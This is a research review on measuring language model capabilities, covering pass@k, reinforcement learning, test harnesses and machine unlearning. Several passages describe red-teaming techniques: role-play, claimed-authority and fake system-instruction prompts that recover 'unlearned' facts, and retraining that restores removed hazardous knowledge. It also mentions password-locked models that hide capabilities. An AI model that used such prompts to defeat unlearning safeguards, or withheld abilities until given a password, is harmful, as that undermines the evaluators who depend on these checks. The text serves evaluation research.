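A new prompt can make a model succeed by teaching it the task, so success alone doesn't show that the model already had the capability. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't effectively supply the capability. For example, the prompt may ask the model to translate like a professional but may not include a French–English dictionary. This adds a restriction to the conditional analysis of capability, which requires only that a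 model succeed under some set of background conditions.

Worked examples in a prompt are harder to classify than a dictionary. Suppose a prompt contains five film reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", and then a sixth for the model to label. The five examples might teach the model how to judge a review, or they might just show that judging reviews is the task, if the model learned how in pretraining.

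In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) put random labels on the examples in prompts to test whether models learn the task from them. Accuracy hardly fell on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks, so the models can't have been relying much on correct labels. The examples still showed what the inputs looked like, which labels to choose from and how to format an answer.

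Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated recognizing a known task from learning a new one. In one version, they gave the examples random labels, so the models could rely only on recognition. In another, they replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, so the models had to learn from the examples what each symbol meant. Larger models learned the symbols better, and large models also improved with more examples, while recognition changed much less.

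A model that learns from a prompt that "@" stands for a positive review has learned a new convention, but it probably uses an ability it already had to tell which reviews are positive. The same prompt can therefore teach one part of a task and reveal an existing ability to do another.

Donoway and colleagues' theory helps explain why one example can be such an effective reminder. A correct response to "What is 2 + 2?" might be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", depending on what the person wants. If a model can give all three, one example is enough to identify which is wanted. If 1,024 rules were equally likely and one example happened to fit only one of them, that example would provide ten bits of information, even if its label were just yes or no. Such examples must be rare, since a yes-or-no label can't provide more than one bit on average.

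They developed this argument for fine-tuning, but the same reasoning applies to an example in a prompt. However, a reminder in the prompt can fail even when the model has the capability. Greenblatt and colleagues' MMLU prompts contained a correctly answered example, and the locked model still learned to answer badly. Fine-tuning restored its performance.

### Pass@k and reinforcement learning for reasoning

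Developers have used reinforcement learning to make language models much better at mathematics and programming. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful solutions more likely and the unsuccessful ones less likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches the model new reasoning or makes it more reliable at using reasoning it already had.

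Much of the argument is about pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of success, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, since $1-0.98^{64}\approx0.73$. Someone who saw only one attempt would probably conclude that the model couldn't solve the problem.

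Training can raise the score for one attempt while lowering it for 64. Suppose that half of the problems in a test are fairly hard for the base model, the model before reinforcement learning, and the other half are very hard:

| | Success per attempt, fairly hard | Success per attempt, very hard | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 50% | 2% | 26% | 86% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

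On an ordinary test with one attempt per problem, the trained model scores far higher than the base model. But it can no longer solve the very hard problems, which the base model could usually solve given enough attempts.

Yue and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that something like this happens in real models. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), they found that standard training often improved pass@1 without increasing what the model could solve in many attempts, and sometimes reduced it. One reason is that a model loses some of its rarer solutions as it concentrates on its most successful kinds. Another is that training rewards only solutions that the model finds, and it may never find a new way of reasoning on the problems where it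 most needs one.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, show how large an improvement is possible without anything new. Developers often reward good answers while penalizing the model for moving away from the base model. In the ideal case, the trained model gives an answer $y$ the probability

$$q(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

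where $p_0(y)$ is its probability in the base model, $R(y)$ is its reward, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. For $\beta=0.2$ this is about 148, which turns a success rate of 2% into 75%. But a success rate of one in a million only rises to about 0.015%, and zero remains zero.

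Language models give most strings of text at least a tiny probability, so Li and Liu consider what a model can produce within a realistic budget of attempts and computation. In their terms, training elicits a capability if it makes solutions already within that budget more frequent, and creates one if it brings new solutions within it. Either can happen with reinforcement learning or with fine-tuning on demonstrations. For instance, demonstrations from a stronger model may contain solutions that the base model would practically never have found.

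### Longer training and newly combined skills

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training they examined was too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer on many kinds of problems, with measures to keep its solutions varied. The trained model did better than its base model at many values of $k$ and solved some problems on which the base model failed in every attempt.

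Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for new combinations of known skills in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught a model to apply individual transformations to strings of text, then trained it on pairs of them with reinforcement learning. The model learned to combine transformations in ways it had not practiced, including in longer chains. Training it to imitate correct solutions did not have this effect.

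*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this, supported by experiments. Training on problems simple enough for the model to solve can improve the separate steps of a solution, which then makes longer solutions possible. For example, if a hypothetical problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 20% of the time, it gets all five right in only 0.032% of attempts, and pass@64 is about 2%. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 59% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* likewise argues that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve if the training problems follow a planned progression, called a curriculum.

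Whether the five-step solution is a new capability depends partly on how many attempts the model gets. The untrained model in the example would have a 96% chance of finding it in 10,000 attempts. Both sides could accept these numbers and still disagree about what to call the change. Either way, success rates of 59% and 0.032% per attempt are very different for someone who wants to know what the model can usefully do.

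A model is also more likely to succeed by luck when $k$ is high. On a test whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a model that guesses at random has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. A base model may therefore solve some problems at large $k$ without any valid reasoning. And if a capability is something a model does reliably, one success among many failures hardly counts as one unless something can pick out the correct attempt.

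Pass@k can also miss existing capabilities because it repeats attempts with the same prompt. A model locked to output random text without the password will almost never write a working program without it, even in thousands of attempts. If fine-tuning unlocked the model, pass@k would rise from zero to a high value even though the training had taught it nothing about programming. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* counts newly solvable problems as a sign that a model's reasoning capacity has grown. This is reasonable for a base model that nobody has locked, but it assumes that no other prompt would have let the model solve those problems before training.

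### The same model in two test setups

Results can also depend on the software around a model, which controls what the model sees at each step and how much of its earlier work it keeps. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Its scores depend on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so 70.3% does not mean that the model completed 70.3% of the games.

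OpenAI had investigated the effect of the setup a few months earlier, after its GPT-5.6 Sol did unexpectedly badly. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see only its past moves and some brief notes. Once this record got too long, the setup also dropped the oldest part. Keeping the reasoning, and summarizing a long record instead of cutting it off, raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and reduced the amount of text the model wrote to a sixth.

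In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports an even larger difference in points for the first GPT-6 Astra. The adapted setup again preserved the model's reasoning and condensed long records.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
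| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |

For GPT-6 Astra, these are the best scores across six levels of reasoning effort. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapted setup. In games it solved in both setups, it used about half as much text in the adapted one. Each comparison used the same model, so the low standard scores evidently didn't reflect a lack of ability in the weights.

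Unlike in the password experiments, the model in the games has to learn something new. Nobody teaches it the rules, so it has to discover them as it plays and store them in its reasoning or notes. When the standard setup discards that reasoning, the model forgets parts of the game and has to relearn them before the game is over, even though its weights haven't changed. The adapted setup lets the model keep its own discoveries without giving it outside information, as a dictionary would.

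Results obtained with tools are harder to judge. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra with the ability to run programs, and the model wrote maze solvers and other small tools for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people who set the human baseline had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

ARC Prize now publishes both standard and adapted scores. Standard scores compare models under identical, minimal conditions, while adapted scores measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. The adapted score is the better guide to what a model can do. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, accepts general-purpose settings that are open to all users and not designed for the test, as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported. Even an adapted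 score is only a lower limit on a model's ability, and GPT-5.6 Sol might well have scored above 38.3% with a different setup.

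## How unlearning methods work and what questioning the model shows

Unlearning methods are meant to make a trained model behave as if chosen material had never been in its training data. Privacy laws in the European Union and California let people request the deletion of their personal data, copyright holders object to models that reproduce their books, and developers don't want their models to help anyone build a weapon. In each case, someone has to judge whether the material is gone, and the easiest check is to question the model.

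### Retraining from scratch and its substitutes

The surest method, exact unlearning, is to discard the model and train a new one on everything except the forget set, the material to be removed. The new model can't have kept anything from the forget set because it was never trained on it, so it is also the control that savings experiments need.

Few developers can afford to retrain a model for every deletion request. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Retraining is practical mainly when the material entered the model during a short fine-tuning run, because the developer then has to repeat only that run.

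Approximate unlearning instead fine-tunes the existing model until it behaves roughly like a retrained one. Most methods combine an objective that lowers performance on the forget set with one that preserves performance on the retain set, the material the model should keep. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) groups twelve methods by whether they push the model's outputs away from the old ones, disrupt its internal activity, or train it to decline to answer.

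### Making the old answers less probable

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary training update, so it raises the loss on the forget set instead of lowering it. The loss on an example is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the right answer, so raising the loss makes the old answers less probable.

The loss has no upper limit. Cutting an answer's probability from 10% to 1% raises the loss by 2.3, and cutting it from 0.001% to 0.0001% raises it by another 2.3, even though the model stopped giving the answer long before. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed for a simple classifier that the updates don't shrink once the model has stopped predicting the old answer. The updates keep changing weights that other knowledge also depends on. In the paper's language-model experiments, the model briefly came somewhat closer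 to a retrained one, then lost its general abilities and wrote gibberish.

A retrained model wouldn't assign extremely low probabilities to all the old answers. Lu and colleagues found that the probabilities one gave to the right answers in a forget set varied widely, since some answers are easier to predict from the remaining data than others. One question asked which of an author's books best shows the influence of his father's work as a radiologist. The retrained model made up a plausible title, while a collapsed model repeated the word "keen". An objective that only rewards improbable text favors the collapsed model's response.

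Gradient difference adds a term for the retain set. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, write it as

$$L_{\text{diff}}=-L(\text{forget set})+L(\text{retain set}),$$

and training makes the total as small as possible. In their version, the model sees one randomly chosen retained example for each forgotten one. This did less damage than gradient ascent alone. But the first term is still unlimited, so it can outweigh the second, and the second directly protects only the kinds of material that the sample covers.

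Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the push fade. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers, and kept only the worse ones, which here are the answers to forget. If $r$ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, the loss is the average over the forget set of

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\ln\left(1+r^{\beta}\right).$$

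Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent update multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. With $\beta=1$, the multiplier starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 when the answer is ten times less probable than at the start, and to 0.02 when it is a hundred times less probable. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the method becomes gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. But NPO still does some damage. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) found that it reduced a model's general performance by an average of 17% across three forget sets.

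Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) point out in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* that the objective also doesn't specify what the model should say instead. The probability taken from the old answer could go to a sensible alternative or to nonsense. Their method, MASC, compares each original word with the model's most probable alternatives and stops once enough of the original words no longer dominate. This limits how much the weights change, but an original word that no longer dominates may still be almost as probable as the top alternative. Lu and colleagues' method, DareU, trains a classifier to predict whose data an answer came from, then rewards the model for answers that the classifier doesn't trace to the people who asked for deletion.

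### Disrupting internal activity and teaching new answers

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activity. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it for hazardous knowledge. While the model reads text from the forget set, training pushes the activity at a chosen layer towards a fixed random direction, as *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains. While it reads harmless text, training holds the activity close to what it was in the original model. In symbols, the method minimizes the average of

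$$\left\|h(x_{\text{forget}})-c\,u\right\|^2+\alpha\left\|h(x_{\text{retain}})-h_{\text{original}}(x_{\text{retain}})\right\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the activity, $u$ is the random direction, $c$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the method protects the retain set.

The later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the text is about a forbidden subject. The objective doesn't require the facts to be removed from the weights. If the model represents harmless biology in much the same way as hazardous biology, its performance on harmless biology will get worse too. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes this to the push disturbing every feature of the activity, including those that the two kinds of text share.

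Another approach trains the model to give new answers to the same questions. Maini and colleagues used a hundred versions of "I don't know" as the new answers, combined with ordinary training on the retain set. Alternate preference optimization (AltPO), from *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024), teaches the model plausible false answers and makes the true ones less probable.

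Both versions can spread to questions they weren't meant for. A model trained to say it doesn't know about twenty authors may start saying the same about the others. Lu and colleagues mention that refusals can also compromise privacy, because if a model declines to discuss only certain people, anyone can work out who asked to be deleted. Training a model to give a new answer to an old question may also fail to remove the old fact. Later training often changes answers by accident, and in such cases the old fact has turned out to be still there.

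### What the benchmarks measure

TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, uses invented people so that researchers know exactly where a model's information came from. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. A model learns all 4,000 pairs through fine-tuning and then has to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. A second copy, fine-tuned only on the remaining authors, is the retrained model.

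For each question about a forgotten author, Maini and colleagues calculate a truth ratio:

$$R=\frac{\text{average probability of several wrong answers}}{\text{probability of the right answer}}.$$

They adjust the probabilities for answer length, and they reword the right answer so that a model gets no credit for memorizing one phrasing. A low ratio suggests that the model knows the answer.

Forget quality compares these ratios between the unlearned and retrained models. If 60% of the retrained model's ratios are below 0.8 but 80% of the unlearned model's are, the gap at 0.8 is 20 percentage points. A standard statistical test finds the largest such gap, and forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A score near 1 means the test detects no difference between the two models. The AltPO paper counts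 anything above 0.05 as success, and *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) still uses the same definition of forget quality.

A p-value is an awkward score because it depends on the number of questions. A gap of 30 points passes the 0.05 threshold with the 40 questions about two authors, but a gap of only 10 points fails with the 400 questions about twenty authors. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) adds that the score changes considerably depending on whether the test uses the original answers or the reworded ones.

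TOFU also measures model utility, which combines nine scores for the retained authors, real authors and general facts. The early methods did badly on both measures. None of the four that Maini and colleagues tested reached a forget quality of 0.05 for two authors, and with larger forget sets the models that scored well on forget quality were unusable. Removing ten authors with gradient difference did the most damage to knowledge of the other invented authors, less to knowledge of real authors, and only slight damage to general facts. One would expect this if similar facts share more of the weights.

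WMDP is a set of several thousand multiple-choice questions that Li and colleagues published as a stand-in for knowledge useful in biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Experts wrote questions close to the dangerous material and removed the sensitive ones. Each question has four options, so a successful method should bring accuracy down to about 25%, the level of guessing, while scores on general tests stay high. The benchmark uses chance as its baseline rather than a model retrained without the hazardous texts, which might well score above 25% by reasoning from ordinary biology.

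MUSE tests the removal of real text, using BBC news articles in one version and the Harry Potter books in the other. Di Gennaro and colleagues distinguish between reproducing such text word for word and giving the same information in reply to a reworded question. A method could stop a model from reciting the text but leave it mostly able to answer reworded questions about it.

### How methods score in 2026

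Unlearning now looks largely successful on these benchmarks. Many methods score above 0.9 for forget quality on TOFU. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports a method that scores close to chance on WMDP while keeping more general ability than most of its competitors. MASC does about as well as established methods on TOFU and both versions of MUSE, with far less computation. Di Gennaro and colleagues also found that larger models performed better on the retain set after unlearning, while their scores on the forgotten material stayed about the same.

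Scores for retained knowledge can hide a good deal of damage. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) reports TOFU results for a three-billion-parameter model, including results for the stronger variant of the method from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*. After that variant was used to remove two authors, model utility was 0.57, slightly above the original model's 0.56. But the model's answers about the retained authors became much less accurate as measured by ROUGE-L, which counts how much of the reference wording appears in the same order. The score fell from 79% to 64%, while the retrained model scored 81%. Only three of the nine numbers in model utility concern the retained authors, so the other six can offset a loss there.

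Fixed tests also miss damage in areas they don't cover. Ko, Just and Fleming (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, searched for harmless questions that models could no longer answer properly after unlearning. In the worst case, unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical responses to 98.7% of the test questions, all of which the original model could answer.

### Strategic questions about two invented authors

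*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested whether a good forget-quality score means that the information is hard to get back. The researchers taught Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, about all 200 TOFU authors and then applied six unlearning methods to copies of it. Four methods changed the weights: NPO, its simplified version SimNPO, AltPO and RMU. The other two changed only the input. SPUL puts a short string of learned numbers in front of each question, and ICUL adds worked examples to the prompt, including a wrong answer to the question about to be asked.

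They then questioned the four models with changed weights about the two authors in the smallest forget set. Another language model wrote the prompts in eight styles and revised those that failed. Some prompts gave the model a role to play, claimed special authority or imitated system instructions. Others reworded the question, made it hypothetical or multiple-choice, asked for a structured response, or gave the model a text to complete. A separate model scored how much of the right answer each response revealed, from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

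| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors | Recovery rate, 2 authors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| ICUL (prompt only) | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | not tested |
| SPUL (prompt only) | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | not tested |
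| No unlearning | – | – | – | 87.5% |

The recovery rates after unlearning are only 3 to 15 percentage points below the rate for what Gupta and colleagues call the unprotected base model, presumably the model that had learned about all the authors. SimNPO has an almost perfect forget quality but a recovery rate of 75%.

The style of the question strongly affected how often it recovered unlearned information. Prompts that claimed authority or imitated system instructions succeeded 82.5–90% of the time. Simple rewording and hypothetical questions did nearly as well, at 77.5–85%, so much of the effect didn't require elaborate prompts. Multiple-choice questions recovered the least, at 45–50% for three of the methods and 70% for RMU. The judge's scores for any two methods were at most weakly correlated, so testing one unlearned model reveals little about which questions will recover information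 from another.

Two of the methods change only the prompt and leave every weight unchanged, so the model retains everything it learned about the authors. Both methods still had forget quality scores well above 0.05 for two authors. A model can therefore pass on forget quality while retaining all of that information.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that these two methods break down as the forget set grows. The scores do collapse, but the number of questions also rises from 40 to 400, which makes the test better at detecting a difference from the retrained model. Calculated from the p-values, SPUL's largest gap from the retrained model was about 22.5 percentage points for two authors, 17 for ten and 14 for twenty, so by this measure it got closer to that model as the forget set grew.

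### Problems with the recovery rates

The rates of 73–84% probably overstate how much the models revealed. Gupta and colleagues had a person check ten responses without seeing the judge's decisions, and the person agreed with the judge on seven. In one disagreement, the right answer was that an author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The SimNPO model said they were an architect and a journalist, and the judge gave this 0.739 out of 1.

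They defend the judge partly by showing that its scores correlate strongly with ROUGE-L (0.924). That correlation is also a concern, because a wrong answer in the expected form shares many words with the right one. Maini and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B had a ROUGE score of 0.36 on TOFU before it had learned anything about the authors. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, retrained models score about 0.4 on the authors they never saw. The judge's scale is different, but a threshold of 0.2 looks low for distinguishing knowledge from a fluent guess, especially when failed prompts are retried.

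Some right answers are also easy to guess. In the study's main example, a SimNPO model correctly names Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. GPT-4 had based the authors' names partly on their birthplaces, so a model never trained on this author could have given the same answer.

The study lacks a recovery rate for the retrained model, so its figures can't establish what share of the knowledge NPO removed. If the retrained model's rate were 60% with the same prompts and judge, only the 27.5 points between that and the base model's 87.5% would reflect knowledge of the authors, and NPO's drop of 14.7 points would mean it had removed about half of that knowledge. If the retrained model's rate were 10%, NPO would have removed about a fifth.

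The individual responses are better evidence than the averages. An AltPO model correctly said that Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt, in almost exactly the words of the training answer. An NPO model exactly reproduced a 27-word sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his writing. The model couldn't have guessed a sentence like that, and the prompt didn't contain it. Both models had forget-quality scores of 0.919.

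Gupta and colleagues also translated the questions into seven other languages, without the strategic wording. Only 33 of 1,116 responses (about 3%) counted as leaks, but this low rate may reflect the scoring method rather than how hard the facts were to reach in other languages. A response counted as a leak if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, was above 0.3. If the models replied in the language of the question and the reference answers were in English, even a perfect reply in Arabic would have scored close to zero. The leak rate was 10% for German and zero for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, which fits this explanation. Gupta and colleagues warn that they didn't check the threshold against human judgments and that the two leak rates aren't directly comparable.

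### What an answer proves and what silence leaves open

A recovered answer shows that the information is still available to the model, unless the prompt supplied it or the model guessed correctly. A prompt can supply an answer without stating it. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that computer-optimized inputs can make a model produce any information, whether or not it was in the training data. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found more generally that some tests add substantial new information to the model, so they may reteach what they are supposed to detect.

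Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that a model may also keep a supposedly forgotten fact implicitly, through related facts. For example, a model that has lost a woman's nationality might still infer it from the national team she played for. A person who wanted the nationality kept secret has reason to complain whether the model stores it or infers it. But a model retrained without the statement of her nationality could make the same inference, so this kind of recovery doesn't show that the unlearning method did worse than retraining.

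Failure to recover an answer proves much less. Gupta and colleagues' prompts failed 12.5% of the time on the base model, from which nothing had been removed, assuming it had learned about all the authors. For NPO, multiple-choice questions alone gave a recovery rate of 47.5%, while imitation system instructions alone gave 87.5%.

A model can fail a question once and answer the same question correctly later. Benchmarks often score only the response built from the model's most probable next words, while ordinary users get responses with some randomness. *Leak@k* measures how likely forgotten information is to appear in at least one of $k$ such responses. On TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, models treated with almost all of the unlearning methods it examined still revealed the information without any special prompts. As with pass@k, extra tries bring out rare answers but also more lucky guesses, so the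 retrained model should get the same number of tries.

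## Experiments that retrain an unlearned model

Retraining an unlearned model on the lost facts may teach them again, so a high score afterwards doesn't show that any of them survived. The speed of recovery is a clue only when compared with a baseline, which tests of unlearning often lack. Some unlearning methods also try to make later training slower, so slow relearning may mean only that the weights have become hard to train.

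### Testing facts that the retraining leaves out

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by never retraining a model on the facts they test. They start with independent facts, so knowing all but one of them wouldn't help someone work out the last. They apply an unlearning method to the whole set, retrain the model on a randomly chosen part, T, and test it on the rest, V. Since T contains no information about V, correct answers about V must come from information still in the weights. Zheng and colleagues used the same kind of split to study accidental forgetting.

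Retraining on T can help with V because the unlearning method treated both the same way. If the method mainly suppressed the model's answers to a certain kind of question, training the model to answer some of those questions should restore its answers to the rest. Stone and Jupp's theorem on partial relearning gives a similar reason why relearning some facts can restore others when unlearning has damaged weights they share.

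The test is an attempt to measure something that Deeb and Roger define exactly. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a second world in which it dates from 1949, and suppose that developers in both worlds train a model and then make it unlearn the year. The unlearning has removed the information only if nobody could examine the finished weights and tell, better than by guessing, which world they came from. The weights may still differ, because training involves random choices, but the difference must not depend on the year. In symbols,

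$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

where $Y$ is the right answer, $\theta$ stands for the weights after the original training, and $U(\theta)$ for the weights after unlearning. The quantity $I$, called mutual information, is the number of bits that the weights reveal about the answer. With two equally likely years, there is one bit to reveal. If the best possible examination of the weights identified either year correctly 90% of the time, they would still contain about 0.53 bits.

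This is stricter than requiring wrong answers. A model that said 1949 in our world and 1948 in the other would always be wrong, yet its answers would reveal the year perfectly. Roger makes a similar point in the comments on his post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*. A reader had suggested that cutting everything about Harry Potter out of a model might leave a hole shaped so that a little fine-tuning would restore the missing facts, in which case the test might be too harsh on a method that had really removed the information. Roger replied that if fine-tuning can easily turn the hole back into the facts, a malicious user might manage it too. The objection is also much weaker for independent facts, such as strangers' birthdays, because a hole that determines a birthday still contains that information in Deeb and Roger's sense.

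The definition covers only facts that are practically impossible to guess. Nobody can calculate the quantity directly for a real model, because that would require training models in the other world. High accuracy on V shows that the information is present. If accuracy is near chance, little of the information is probably left, but another method might still recover it.

### The 88% result and the random birthdays

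Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion weights, on four sets of questions:

| Dataset | Questions about | How the model learned the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major 20th-century events | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam subjects, grouped so that the groups have little in common | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | WMDP subjects, without overlapping or skill-based questions | Pretraining |
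| Random Birthdays | Birth years chosen at random for invented names | Fine-tuning |

They retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157 others. The unlearning used plain statements, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions, because a method should remove a fact and not just one way of asking about it. They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that lowered accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. Their measure was

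$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on }T}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model after retraining on }T}.$$

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Weak unlearning doesn't seem to explain this, because on the Years questions, retraining still recovered much of V even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retained material to 25%.

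Recovery rates should be compared with the rate a model would get by guessing, rather than with zero. If the original model scores 80% on four-option questions, a model that knew nothing would score about 25%, which is a recovery rate of 31%. An unlearned model with an 88% recovery rate would score about 70%, so it has recovered just over 80% of the original model's accuracy above guessing. Deeb and Roger also picked the training settings that gave the best accuracy on V, which slightly favors recovery. Neither point changes the conclusion that these methods left most of the facts in the weights.

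For the birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%. As a check on independence, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and it reached at most 31.2% on V. If the model that knew the birthdays scored close to 100%, a recovery rate below 35% is about what a model with no knowledge of them would get. By this test, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, both fairly simple methods, may have removed nearly all knowledge of the birthdays.

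Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse than those from pretraining. That is plausible, but they had only one dataset of facts learned through fine-tuning, and RMU failed to remove even those. Whatever the cause, benchmarks such as TOFU may make a method look better than it would on facts from pretraining, because they test the removal of invented facts that the model learned through fine-tuning.

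### Ways to pass or fail the test misleadingly

To see whether the test can detect well-hidden knowledge, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew contained some. They trained only the first half of the model's layers on the birthdays, until the model reached 98% accuracy. Then they froze those layers and did the unlearning in the second half, so the first half kept what it had learned. They also made the model keep answering questions about other random birthdays, to prevent the unlearning from suppressing birthdays in general. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays to forget and stayed at 82% on the others. Retraining on T quickly raised accuracy on V to 83%.

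The test could still miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, because recovering one fact would then not help recover the others. Roger describes a worse case, in which a model gives its facts only when the prompt contains a password and also resists fine-tuning. The facts would still be in the weights, but the test would not detect them. He thinks making a model lastingly resistant to fine-tuning is close to hopeless, which is bad for developers who publish weights but makes the test more trustworthy. He and Deeb retrained a model whose developers had used RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After a wide search over training settings, the model did as well on the held-out questions as the original model did after fine-tuning.

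Skills are hard to test this way at all. Nobody can divide the ability to program into two parts such that practice with one teaches nothing about the other. (Roger thinks that much of a skill may depend on facts, such as the syntax of a programming language, which might allow a partial test.)

Multiple-choice questions are also an easy test of recovery, since recognizing an answer is easier than producing it. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, found that retraining a model treated with RMU easily restored its multiple-choice answers but not its ability to complete sentences. Some of the knowledge behind the 88% may likewise be too weak for the model to state without a list of options.

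### Recovery from loosely related text

Hu and colleagues tested how little the retraining text needs to have in common with the lost material. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on Harry Potter material, made it unlearn the material, and retrained it on excerpts without any sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model generated "Emily", and the retrained one generated "Hermione Granger". They also made another model unlearn ten authors from the TOFU dataset, then retrained it on questions that left out one book by each author. In both experiments, the retrained models produced the missing names or titles in more than 70% of cases if the unlearning had been brief. Longer unlearning made recovery harder, and longer retraining didn't always help.

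Retraining on text from outside the forget set could also bring back unlearned material. After a model had unlearned an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, retraining it on general facts about the characters helped it continue passages from the excerpt, sometimes word for word. Those facts don't contain the excerpt's wording, so the model must have retained that wording.

The results on WMDP support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. A language model graded answers on a scale from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.9. Three unlearned versions averaged 1.0–1.7, then 5.1–5.2 after retraining on public text that didn't contain the answers. But gradient ascent can leave a model writing gibberish, and almost any ordinary text should help such a model write coherently again. A grader that rewards relevant, readable answers would then give higher scores even if the model had recovered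 no knowledge. Retraining a model that had never learned the material would show how much of the gain came from readability.

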